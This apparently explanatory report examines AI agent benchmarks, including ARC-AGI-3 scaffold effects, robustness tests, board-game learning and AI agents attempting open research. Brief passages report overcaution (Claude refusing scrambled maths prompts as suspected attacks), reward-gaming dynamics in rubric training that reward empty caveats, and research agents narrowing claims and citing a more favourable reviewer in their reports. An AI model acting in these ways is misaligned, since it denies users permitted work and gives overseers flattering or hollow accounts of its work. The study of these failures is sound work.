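Each ARC-AGI-3 game uses a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to work out what the keys do, what the objects are and how to win by trial and error. The ARC Prize Foundation designed the games, and its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that they contain no letters, numbers, recognisable pictures or conventions such as green for "go", which makes general knowledge less useful. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine rules from earlier ones. *Schema* (2026) counts 25 public games with 183 levels, 55 semi-private games for the organisers' own evaluations, and 55 private games for a competition.

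An agent has to be quick as well as successful. Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, sets out the scoring. If a typical human tester completed a level in h actions and the agent took a actions, the agent's score for the level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\; \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. For a game with n levels, of which the agent completes the first k, the score is

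$$E = \frac{\min\left(\sum_{l=1}^{k} l,\; \sum_{l=1}^{k} l\,S_l\right)}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}$$

In a six-level game, the level weights add up to 21. An agent that plays the first three levels at human speed and then gets stuck scores 6/21, or 29%. An agent that finishes all six levels but takes twice as many actions as a person scores 25%. A low score can therefore mean that the agent never understood the game or understood it slowly.

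Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for an hour or run a program between two moves without losing points. But a model that forgets what it has learned must use more moves to relearn it, and the squared penalty for those moves lowers its score sharply.

### Two settings worth 25 points

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol officially scored only 7.8% on these games, although it had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to two features of ARC Prize's scaffold.

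The scaffold deleted Sol's private reasoning after every action. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans or ideas behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each move. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A full grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, Sol could see at most the last 42 grids.

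OpenAI built a version of the scaffold that kept the reasoning from one move to the next and compacted old messages instead of dropping them, as ChatGPT and Codex do. With it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens. In one game where no leading model had got past the first level, Sol finished all six levels. OpenAI estimates from the game records that the average human tester scored 48%.

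OpenAI was testing its own model, so it had an interest in a higher score. It also reports one result for the two settings together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. But the model and the games were the same in both runs, so familiarity with the public games can't explain the difference. Extra reasoning can't explain it either, because Sol wrote far less when it had access to its earlier reasoning.

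### GPT-6 Astra in two scaffolds

ARC Prize now reports results from two scaffolds. Its Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only whatever notes the model writes. Its Provider Adapter harness manages context with the developer's own methods, which for OpenAI means keeping the hidden reasoning and using compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results on the semi-private games for six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

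| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost | Provider Adapter: score | Provider Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | $49,791 | 96.7 | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5 | $38,166 | 98.0 | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6 | $48,090 | 98.4 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8 | $40,705 | 99.9 | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | $37,317 | 98.4 | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7 | $26,098 | 98.6 | $17,332 |

The top and bottom rows make a small experiment with two scaffolds and two effort levels. Between the worst combination (Standard, no effort) and the best (Adapter, max effort), the score rises by 63.4 points. How much of the rise we credit to the scaffold depends on which change we make first. If we change the scaffold first, it adds 61.5 points and effort adds 1.9. If we raise the effort first, it adds 27.5 points and the scaffold adds 35.9. The usual solution is to average over the two orders:

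$$\text{scaffold} = \frac{61.5 + 35.9}{2} = 48.7 \qquad \text{effort} = \frac{27.5 + 1.9}{2} = 14.7$$

Statisticians call these averages main effects, and they call it an interaction when the effect of one change depends on the other. The two changes interact here, since the gain from extra effort is 25.6 points larger in the Standard harness than in the Adapter.

That interaction may reflect the 100% ceiling on scores, which left the Adapter only 3.3 points for effort to gain, so it doesn't show that reasoning hardly matters once a model can remember its earlier thoughts. Effort recovered 42% of the missing points in the Standard harness and 58% in the Adapter, so by this measure it helped at least as much in the Adapter. But the Adapter's 1.9-point gain from effort may be chance, because its scores at the other effort levels vary between 98.0% and 99.9% in no clear order. Finding out whether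 the interaction is real would require harder games.

The main effects also depend on which rows are compared. If we used the low-effort rows instead of the rows with no reasoning, the effects would be 58 points for the scaffold and 23 for effort, because Astra scored much lower in the Standard harness with a little reasoning than with none. ARC Prize doesn't explain this result. Without hidden reasoning, Astra may have put more of its thinking into the notes, which the Standard harness keeps.

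The table covers only Astra, so it can't show how much of the score is due to the model itself. The earlier result for Sol allows a rough comparison. With much the same two settings, Sol reached 38% and Astra nearly 100%, so the settings don't make up for a weaker model, although the two models played different games.

### Added ability or a handicap removed

OpenAI thinks the ordinary scaffold handicaps its models. It trains them with access to their earlier reasoning, so a scaffold that discards that reasoning puts them in unfamiliar conditions. The results fit this explanation well. According to ARC Prize, the Adapter gives Astra its own earlier reasoning and a way to shorten long histories, but no hints about the games. Astra also used 49% fewer tokens in the Adapter across the public and semi-private games it solved in both scaffolds, so the higher score didn't come from using more computing.

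ARC Prize defends the Standard harness by arguing that it supplies all the information a player needs, and that a future general intelligence should be able to win with it. If deciding what to write down is part of the ability being tested, the Adapter does part of the task for the model. ARC Prize also can't see the hidden reasoning, so outsiders can't check what Astra carries from one move to the next.

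The handicap explanation seems more convincing when the question is whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game. The human testers remembered their own thoughts between moves, and a test that took those thoughts away would have been a poor measure of how well people learn. The Standard score still better predicts how Astra will do in other people's software, some of which discards reasoning in the same way.

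Scaffolds can remove a handicap, but they can also add ability, and an experiment by Banwait illustrates both. He gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of one game. With the grid as a block of numbers, the model used 200 to 300 actions and never finished. With a picture of the same grid, it finished in 12 to 24 actions, and when it could also write Python programs, it needed 6, against about 10 for a person. Banwait ran this comparison only once, so the exact numbers mean little. ARC Prize wanted to test reasoning rather than perception, so the picture arguably removed a handicap. On a harder level, the model ran out of moves, but it won in 6 when Banwait told it what each object did and how the rules worked. Working out the rules is most of what the game tests, so this information gave the model much of what it was supposed to discover, as did the solution method in the Towers of Hanoi prompt.

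Code that the model writes is harder to classify as model or scaffold. ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a research scaffold that lets a model write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. A program can try thousands of moves in a simulation without making them in the game, then play only the best. Astra had to understand the rules to write the simulation, but the program did the searching. ARC Prize therefore attributes PRO-LONG results to the model and its tools together, and notes that the human testers had no notepad or code.

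Strands Agents, a company that makes this kind of scaffold, reports in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* that Claude Opus 5 reached that score with file and command-line tools, compared with the model's official 30.16%. The 70-point gap may reflect the choice of games as well as the scaffold, because Strands Agents ran 25 games, the size of the public set, while the official score comes from games that ARC Prize holds back. There seems to be no independent confirmation of the result, though the company has published its code, so others could test it. Banwait lists several other near-perfect scores on the public games, all self-reported.

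### A study that credits the model

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reached a conclusion nearly opposite to the ARC-AGI-3 results. The study analysed more than 25,000 runs of scientific agents in Corral, a set of simulated laboratories. It used three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120b) in two scaffolds, one that followed ReAct's pattern of thoughts and actions and one that used structured requests for tools.

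The tasks covered eight areas. In some, such as running a molecular simulation, the agent mainly had to follow a known procedure. In others, it had to form and test hypotheses about, for example, which ions a solution contained or how the resistors in a hidden circuit were connected. Agents did well on the simpler procedural tasks. Even the best combination of model and scaffold scored below 60% on the broadest versions of the ion task and a molecule identification task.

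To divide the credit, the team first gave the models separate questions on the knowledge and reasoning that each area required. They estimated each model's ability from its answers using item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability together. They then fitted a statistical model to predict whether an agent would succeed at a task.

| Factor | Share of explained variance |
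|---|---|
| Reasoning ability | 41.4% |
| Task area and breadth | 30.1% |
| Scaffold | 1.5% |
| Verbosity | 0.1% |

Variance is the average squared distance of results from their mean. These shares show how the variance explained by the statistical model was divided among the factors. They don't mean that reasoning supplied 41.4% of any agent's score.

The study probably understates how much scaffolds can matter. Its two scaffolds are similar, since both run a model in a loop with the same tools, and they differ far less in memory than ARC Prize's two. Its models differ much more. The version of GPT-4o dates from August 2024 and the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025, and developers made great progress in training models to reason between those dates. The 41.4% that the team's abstract attributes to "the model" also includes some variation between task areas, because the team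 estimated reasoning ability separately for each area, and all three models were strong in some areas and weak in others.

The team also studied how the agents reached their conclusions by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 label each step of a run as, for example, forming a hypothesis, gathering evidence, testing a prediction or changing a belief. In 68% of runs, the agent ignored some of the evidence it had gathered. In 53% it made a claim it never tested, and in 71% it never changed its mind. It revised a belief after contrary evidence in 26% of runs, and used several independent tests on one hypothesis in only 7%.

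Some of these figures are less worrying than they sound. Agents left evidence unused most often on procedural tasks, in 82% of runs, but evidence mattered least there because an agent following a correct procedure has little reason to change its mind. The 60% for hypothesis-driven tasks is more worrying. One of the three models also labelled all the runs, including its own. Still, the pattern was much the same in both scaffolds, which supports the view that the behaviour comes from the models.

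To test whether better context would help, the researchers also started agents off with part of the record of an earlier successful run. On some procedural tasks, one or two good steps were enough to improve the results. On the hypothesis-driven tasks and on planning chemical syntheses, the agents improved only when the record contained nearly the whole solution, up to the last step or two. The researchers conclude that better scaffolds alone can't fix the problem, but they tested only two scaffolds, which is too few to support that conclusion. They didn't try, for example, a scaffold that kept a list of open hypotheses and blocked a final answer until the agent had tested each one.

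### Similar scores at different costs

Two studies of working products also found that the scaffold had little effect on success. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three open-source coding agents. Each combination attempted the same 50 command-line tasks.

| Scaffold | Qwen: solved | MiniMax: solved | Qwen: tokens per solved task | MiniMax: tokens per solved task |
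|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,142 | 36,950 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,201 | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,147,740 | 1,546,977 |

For a given model, success rates differed by at most 8 points between scaffolds, and with 50 tasks even that gap could be due to chance. The paper's counts of solved tasks for the same model and scaffold differ by up to two, or 4 points. The scaffolds failed in different ways. Goose tended to stop when it was stuck, OpenHands-SDK more often submitted a wrong solution or used up its turns, and OpenCode ran out of time.

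The 40-fold difference in tokens is much larger than the differences in success, but it is hard to take at face value. Goose's totals average roughly 550 to 750 tokens per turn, compared with about 26,000 for OpenCode. The instructions and history that an agent sends with every turn would rarely fit in 750 tokens. Vats and Golev used whatever count each scaffold reported, and they accept that different accounting may explain part of the gap. Goose's count probably leaves out most of the repeated text, in which case OpenCode may still use more tokens, but not 40 times as many.

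The same three scaffolds gave similar results in investment banking, a very different field. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) had agents produce the spreadsheets and slide decks that junior bankers make, and marked each set of files against a long list of criteria. Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 52.9% and 53.2% depending on the scaffold, and GPT-5.2 between 54.5% and 56.7%. GPT-5.2 took 1.8 times as long per task in OpenHands as in OpenCode.

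These scaffolds are mature products that give a model broadly the same features, including access to files, a command line and some way to handle a long history. The studies are good evidence that switching between decent coding agents often makes little difference to success, but they provide little evidence about how a decent scaffold compares with a poor one.

### The case for the scaffold

Zhang, Xu and colleagues report much larger gaps in their May 2026 position paper, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. They collected cases in which one model's score changed with the software around it, and they argue that on long tasks the scaffold often matters more than the choice among leading models.

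| Test | Model | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.9 (a standardised scaffold) | 55.4 (Claude Code) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Grok 4 | 58.6 (SWE-agent) | 72–75 (xAI's own scaffold) |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | GPT-5.4 | 69.7 | 77.0 (after automatic tuning of the scaffold) |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34 (a general-purpose scaffold) | 68 (SWE-agent) |

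For comparison, six leading models differed by only 4.9 points on SWE-bench Pro when they all ran in the standardised scaffold. Guo and colleagues trace the idea that scaffolds matter to SWE-agent, whose designers raised a model's score on fixing software bugs by redesigning the commands it used to read and edit files.

The collected cases show that the gaps can be large, but not that they usually are. The researchers were looking for big differences, and several of the higher scores come from companies running their own models in their own software. So the researchers also ran their own experiment, with three models, three scaffolds and 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The minimal scaffold could not shorten the history or retry a failed tool. The improved one could do both. The full one also checked the model's work, watched for repeated actions and could return to an earlier state.

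| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Scores changed by 8.5 to 13 points when the same model ran in a different scaffold, and by 2.5 to 5 points when a different model ran in the same scaffold. The team calculated that the variance between scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance between models.

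They also report that the order of two models reversed in six of nine possible comparisons. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because three of the six reversals depend on a lead of half a point, which is one success in the 200 attempts behind each score.

The design favours the scaffold about as strongly as the laboratory study's favoured the model. The team chose three models because they were almost level on a public ranking, but chose scaffolds that ranged from bare to elaborate. They acknowledge this and limit their claim to long tasks and models of similar strength.

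### Why the answers conflict

The scores in that experiment can show how much depends on the choice of what to compare. For a grid of scores, the total variance splits exactly into a part for the models' averages, a part for the scaffolds' averages and an interaction, which covers whatever the averages leave unexplained:

$$\text{Var}(\text{score}) = \text{Var}(\text{model averages}) + \text{Var}(\text{scaffold averages}) + \text{interaction}$$

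In the actual grid, the scaffolds account for 88% of the variance. Suppose we replace Kimi K2.6 with an invented older model that scores exactly 30 points lower in every scaffold, and then also leave out the full scaffold.

| Comparison | Model | Scaffold | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual grid | 3% | 88% | 9% |
| One weak model in place of Kimi | 92% | 7% | 1% |
| The same, without the full scaffold | 97% | 3% | 0% |

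The scaffold's share falls from 88% to 3%, although each remaining scaffold is as useful as before. Ríos-García's team compared models of very different strength in similar scaffolds and found that the scaffold's share was small, as we would expect from this arithmetic. Both studies can be right about their own comparisons, but neither percentage applies to language models in general.

The kind of task also matters. The best evidence is *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026), which tested four models with each of four general-purpose scaffolds and recorded 52,168 runs, including some extra runs for reference. Splitting the variance of its published average scores in the same way gives very different results for four tests, even though the models and scaffolds were the same.

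| Test | Model | Scaffold | Interaction and chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| VitaBench (service requests over several turns) | 86% | 3% | 11% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) | 58% | 13% | 29% |
| SWE-bench-45 (bugs in real software) | 34% | 34% | 32% |
| LOCA-Bench (planning with a long context) | 9% | 67% | 23% |

A plausible reason is that tasks differ in how much they depend on the scaffold. LOCA-Bench tests planning over a long history, and the scaffold determines how much of that history the model sees. MiniMax M3 scored 87.0% on LOCA-Bench in OpenAI's Codex CLI and between 12.7% and 24.0% in the other three scaffolds. On VitaBench, its scores stayed between 45.1% and 51.0%.

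The interaction between model and scaffold is large enough to change which model scores higher. On SWE-bench-45, DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview beat MiniMax M3 by nearly 6 points in Codex CLI but lost to it by almost 31 points in OpenCode. Anyone who had tested the models in only one of these scaffolds would have been confident in a ranking that might be wrong.

Training may be one source of these interactions. *AGENCYBENCH* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found that models tend to do best in their developer's own scaffold or one tuned for them, as Claude Opus 4.5 did in Anthropic's. OpenAI's explanation for Sol's low scores is consistent with this, since Sol did better under the conditions it was trained in. But a developer's own scaffold isn't always an advantage. On LOCA-Bench, MiniMax M3 scored 11 points more than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 when both ran in OpenAI's Codex CLI.

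Sometimes a low score comes from a mismatch between model and scaffold that has little to do with the model's ability. On ClawMark, which simulates office work over several days, Kimi K2.7 scored 70.4% in the OpenCode scaffold but 12% in both Codex CLI and Pi CLI. Almost every run in those two ended normally, so a check for crashes would not have revealed the problem. In 40.5% of the Pi CLI runs, Kimi reasoned about its next action but never sent the request. That can't be the whole explanation, because those runs scored almost as well as the others, and the same fault was rare in Codex CLI. Still, the OpenCode result shows that Kimi could do much more of the work than its 12% suggested.

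### Dividing the credit in practice

We can't split a score into fixed shares for the model and the scaffold, because the scaffold would score nothing without a model and a model needs some scaffold to make even one move in a game. We can attribute a difference between scores to one or the other only when someone has changed one thing at a time.

Many published comparisons change the model and the scaffold at the same time. Banwait's agent, for example, scored 16.53 on the private ARC-AGI-3 games, 13.7 times the score of an earlier prize winner, and he presents the result as a success for his scaffold. But his table lists Qwen3.8-Flash-Next as his model and the older Qwen 3.6 27B as the winner's, so the ratio reflects the change in model as well as the change in scaffold.

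Zhang, Xu and colleagues recommend two ways to test models. Testers can run every model in the same scaffold, which isolates the differences between models but only for that scaffold. Or they can run at least two models in at least two scaffolds, with the same tasks, time limits and marking, and publish the whole grid of results. Either way, they should describe the scaffold in enough detail for others to rebuild it. The grid is better for dividing credit between model and scaffold because it shows whether the gain from a new scaffold depends on the model.

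The choice of scaffolds should depend on the purpose of the evaluation. A company choosing software for its programmers needs to compare products it might buy, so a bare research scaffold is irrelevant to it. Someone testing what a model can do should give it the memory and tools it was trained with, then check that the scaffold contains no part of the solution.

Good grids are expensive, which may be why there are few of them. The four runs in the small Astra experiment cost about $117,000 in total and covered only one model.

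## Whether the gains carry over to unfamiliar problems

A problem can be unfamiliar because its wording, numbers or size have changed, because it belongs to a domain the model didn't train on, or because it asks for something, such as a research paper, that no program can grade. Leading models now handle most changes in wording. Their results in new domains are mixed but have improved quickly, and the little evidence on open-ended research is discouraging.

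### The same problem in other words

Mirzadeh and colleagues built GSM-Symbolic (2024) from 100 of the school word problems in GSM8K. They found that adding a single irrelevant clause to a problem cut a model's accuracy by up to 65%. In Roger's problem, such a clause might be "3 of the balls are red." A model that has learned to use every number in a problem may subtract the 3.

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (August 2026) reused the same 100 problems. Of the models tested, only GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, had its performance collapse when the prompt contained distracting material. The stronger models also mostly handled rewording and format changes.

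*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) made the test harder by scrambling the text of the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems in 13 reversible ways, without changing the mathematics. Some versions reversed the order of the words, some interleaved two problems, and in others the text ran back and forth across a grid. Where a scramble needed decoding, the prompt explained how to undo it. The table gives the average fall in accuracy for five of the eight models.

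| Model | Average fall |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B | 53% |

Claude's result is weak evidence of how well it reasons, because it refused most of the prompts with rearranged symbols. The team suspects that its safety filters misclassified these prompts as attacks.

The open models did try, but their results make their mathematics look more fragile than it is. Models read tokens rather than letters, so they struggle to reassemble text broken into single letters. Turning the grid from horizontal to vertical changed only the decoding, yet Gemini's score on the 2024 problems fell from 99% to 65% and Qwen's from 16% to about 1%. The decoding also used up part of a 32,000-token limit, and unfinished answers counted as wrong.

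A second experiment avoids this difficulty. Golikov and colleagues put several ordinary problems in one prompt and scored only the last answer. All the open models they tested did worse on the last problem when they had solved others first, even though the earlier problems were irrelevant. This failure is more worrying for anyone who wants a model to work through a long task in a single chain of thought.

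Small disturbances to the input can still make leading models less accurate. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), simulated typing errors lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 0.147 on a scale from 0 to 1 when it reasoned at length, the largest drop among the leading systems. The paper concludes that reasoning amplifies the damage, but its sample of 100 is small for that claim. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026), GPT-5.2 predicted the output of programs with 99.12% accuracy, but its accuracy also fell significantly when the tests were perturbed.

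### Bigger versions of the same puzzle

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested models on increasingly large versions of four puzzles while keeping the rules fixed: the Towers of Hanoi, a checker-swapping game, a stacking task, and a river crossing in which no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built on the same base.

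On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both scored zero on large ones. As the puzzles approached the size at which the reasoning models scored zero, these models also began to write less, although they had plenty of their 64,000 tokens left. The team concluded that the reasoning models had failed to develop general problem-solving abilities for planning.

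One objection was that the puzzles required answers that were too long. A 15-disk Towers of Hanoi needs 32,767 moves, so a model with 64,000 tokens has fewer than two tokens per move. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports a preliminary test in which models instead wrote a program to print the moves, with high accuracy and in fewer than 5,000 tokens. But that program is a standard textbook exercise, so the models may have reproduced it from their training data.

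The length limit also can't explain failures on much smaller puzzles, since seven disks need only 127 moves. Compounding errors explain these failures better. A model that makes each move correctly 99% of the time has a 28% chance of finishing seven disks, 8% for eight, and about 0.003% for ten. We should therefore expect a sudden collapse from a model that has learned the method but occasionally makes a mistake. This doesn't explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles grew.

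The other objection was that some of the river crossings had no solution. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gives the condition. With N pairs and a boat that holds k people, a solution exists only if

$$k \ge 4 \quad \text{or} \quad N \le 2k-1$$

In the river-crossing puzzle, Shojaee's team used a three-person boat whenever there were more than three pairs, which made the puzzle unsolvable with six or more pairs. This invalidates the results for those versions but does not affect the results for the other three puzzles.

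Later models get further before they fail. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that GPT-5-mini solved 73% of a set of Hanoi puzzles of increasing size by itself, and 91% in the researchers' scaffold. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 avoided collapse at the fourth level of Hanoi. All the models solved the first three levels of a puzzle about measuring water with jugs perfectly, but failed the fifth. It's hard to say how much of the improvement in later models reflects better reasoning, since the puzzles became famous in 2025 and developers could have trained on them.

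### From mathematics to other domains

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers mostly uses mathematics and code. In the experiments described above, its effects on other tasks were mixed. Training on Cheng and colleagues' mathematics problems improved Qwen's planning on a single attempt but worsened Gemma's, possibly because Gemma had already had some post-training. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, training on exact instructions slightly lowered the 8B model's scores on open-ended requests and competition mathematics.

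*The Illusion of Thinking* contains some evidence for transfer, which received much less attention than the accuracy collapse it reported. On MATH-500, ordinary models matched reasoning models when both had the same total token budget across many attempts. This fits the view that training only draws out what the base model can already do. On medium-sized puzzles, however, the reasoning models stayed ahead with equal budgets. These puzzles have little to do with contest mathematics, so some habit, perhaps keeping track of the state or abandoning a failing approach, seems to have carried over.

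We can't credit all of that to reinforcement learning, because DeepSeek also trained R1 on example responses, and neither company has disclosed all of its training data. Shojaee and colleagues also found that the reasoning models' lead grew from MATH-500 to AIME 2024 and again to AIME 2025. The older problems may have leaked into training data, which would help the ordinary models match the reasoning models on them. Increasing difficulty could also explain the trend, but people scored higher on the 2025 contest than on the 2024 one. If the older problems did leak, comparisons on old tests understate what reasoning training adds.

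A procedure that fits the new task seems to carry over best, as in the experiments on combining skills. Nobody has shown that training on mathematics makes a model better at new tasks in general.

### Losing at unfamiliar games

The games in ARC-AGI-3 come without instructions, so they directly test how models perform in a new domain. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on them and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. To find out why the scores were so low, ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays and reasoning traces for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. It wrote a correct strategy for each game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with that strategy, and checked the findings by hand.

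The most common failure was to notice what an action did without working out what it was for. In one game, the player has to turn a bucket and then dip it in paint to copy a target. By its sixth step, Opus had seen that one key turned the bucket and that another poured or dipped the paint. It never worked out that it had to combine the two actions, and it scored zero.

The models also mistook new games for Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban or Pong, then wasted moves testing rules from those games. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout, in which a player knocks out bricks with a ball. These analogies came from pretraining, and a superficial likeness was enough to trigger them.

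A model could win a level without understanding it. Opus finished the first level of another game in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported its character. The mistake didn't matter there, but the second level required the player to match shapes and push them. Opus kept clicking on targets and never recovered.

Opus went wrong by settling quickly on a theory, often a false one, and acting on it confidently, while GPT-5.5 considered more ideas, including some correct ones, but didn't commit to them. The comparison is slightly uneven because GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in the official test, so ARC Prize had to study it in a separate mode designed to draw out explanations.

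By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% in the same scaffold, and ARC Prize found that it carried out solutions in fewer actions than the human baseline. Whatever caused the failures in spring was therefore not a permanent feature of language models. The games were hidden from developers, but the style of game was public by then, and outsiders can't tell how much OpenAI trained on similar ones.

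### Learning a board game by playing it

EBR-bench, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, tests whether models improve with practice. It uses Earthborne Rangers, a card-based board game that needs little spatial reasoning and is obscure enough that models probably haven't memorised it. The part Epoch uses has 21 objectives and takes an experienced player two to four hours to play through.

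Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) describes the original design, in which a model played the game 10 or 30 times and only the last fifth of its games counted. The model had the rulebook, a card database and a place for notes. Because its parameters stay fixed, it can keep what it learns only in those notes or in a compacted summary of its history.

GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve over 30 playthroughs. Much of their trouble came from a rule that each point of fatigue removes a card from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. A random player takes 3.5 points of fatigue a round and gets about 5.3 rounds a day, while an expert takes 0.6 and gets about 15. GPT-5.5 and Opus took 2.1 and got 7.7, so they had about half as many rounds as the expert to complete objectives. They also tried few different decks,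 although they could use most of their games to experiment.

When Epoch supplied an experienced player's advice, the models completed 2 to 3.5 more objectives. They still completed far fewer than the expert's 20 and often couldn't follow the advice, so poor notes were only part of the problem.

Epoch AI has since changed its test, *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, which now scores a model on the better of its last two games out of ten. To measure learning, Epoch subtracts the same model's score in a run of only two games, which leaves no time to practise. Around the end of July, the difference was zero or negative for every model. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained 5 objectives from the extra practice in one setting, and other leading models gained between 2 and 3.

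This is evidence of learning on the job, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Changing only the point at which the scaffold compacted the history shifted GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points, or nearly 3 objectives. Generality Labs, an outside auditor, also argued that the set-up held models back, for example by not warning them before compaction. Epoch chose not to add a warning because it wants to measure how well models cope without one.

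GPT-6 Astra got a perfect result in more than half its attempts, according to Epoch AI's page on its researcher Benjamin Ou, by exploiting one overpowered card that let it avoid most of the game's difficulties. The best of the 13 people who completed Epoch's human study had used the same card. Epoch then banned it. The ban makes the benchmark a better test of what Epoch set out to measure, because finding the card, though surely a form of intelligence, doesn't show that a player can manage fatigue or plan an efficient route. Epoch's checks suggest that earlier models would have scored about the same without the card.

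### Rewards for work without an answer key

Most work has no answer that a program can compare with a key. Developers can extend reinforcement learning to it with a rubric, a written list of criteria. A second model, the judge, reads each response and gives it a mark s between 0 and 1 on every criterion. If the criteria have weights w, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

A rubric shows which qualities earned the reward, while an RLHF reward model gives only a single number. A rubric also gives partial credit, so a group of attempts that all fail can still get different scores, which GRPO can learn from.

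However, partial credit can reinforce superficial improvements. Suppose a rubric for research papers gives 5 points for answering the question, 3 for adequate experiments and 2 for claims that stay within the evidence. A draft that makes a bold claim from a weak experiment scores 0. If the model adds caveats without doing more research, the draft earns 2 of the 10 points. In a group where no draft does better, GRPO would reinforce the caveats. Even if the judge marks every criterion correctly, the model will learn to write cautious but useless papers, at least until it happens to produce a better one.

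### Two papers that the experts rejected

Something like this happened without any rubric training in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when data have changed so much that a model that works on tables can no longer be trusted. The answers weren't online, and the papers' authors marked the results.

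Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold, with $3,000 for model calls and further credit for computing. It surveyed the literature, did all the engineering, repaired faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset a paper. The experts found its opening hypotheses sensible and close to their own early ideas, but they scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, a reject and a strong reject.

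The agents gave up on good ideas too soon. They tested their most ambitious hypotheses on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets, got weak results and moved on to less interesting ones. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The other discarded six approaches within 14 hours and never tried a fundamentally different one, though it had 110 hours left. It then argued that no good method existed. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called the step from a few failed signals to this conclusion "a huge leap".

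A copy of the model reviewed both agents' drafts about fifteen times and never recommended acceptance, often for the same reasons the experts later gave. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding qualifications. One outside reviewing tool reviewed the early drafts more favorably, and both agents cited it in their final reports. Models in the Corral laboratories similarly ignored some of their own evidence in 68% of runs.

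The AI reviewer's perfect record of rejecting bad papers is weak evidence that a model judge could train better researchers. The team had no good papers to test it on, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have had the same record.

Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their study. It covered only two papers, the reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and some of the core team were already known for doubting that AI would soon improve itself without limit. The agents also had to hand in a paper, which may have pushed them towards a negative result. The study had no human comparison. The experts had spent months on their papers, and a good researcher with six days might also have failed. However, both agents left more than half of their budget for model calls unspent, so a shortage of resources doesn't explain much.

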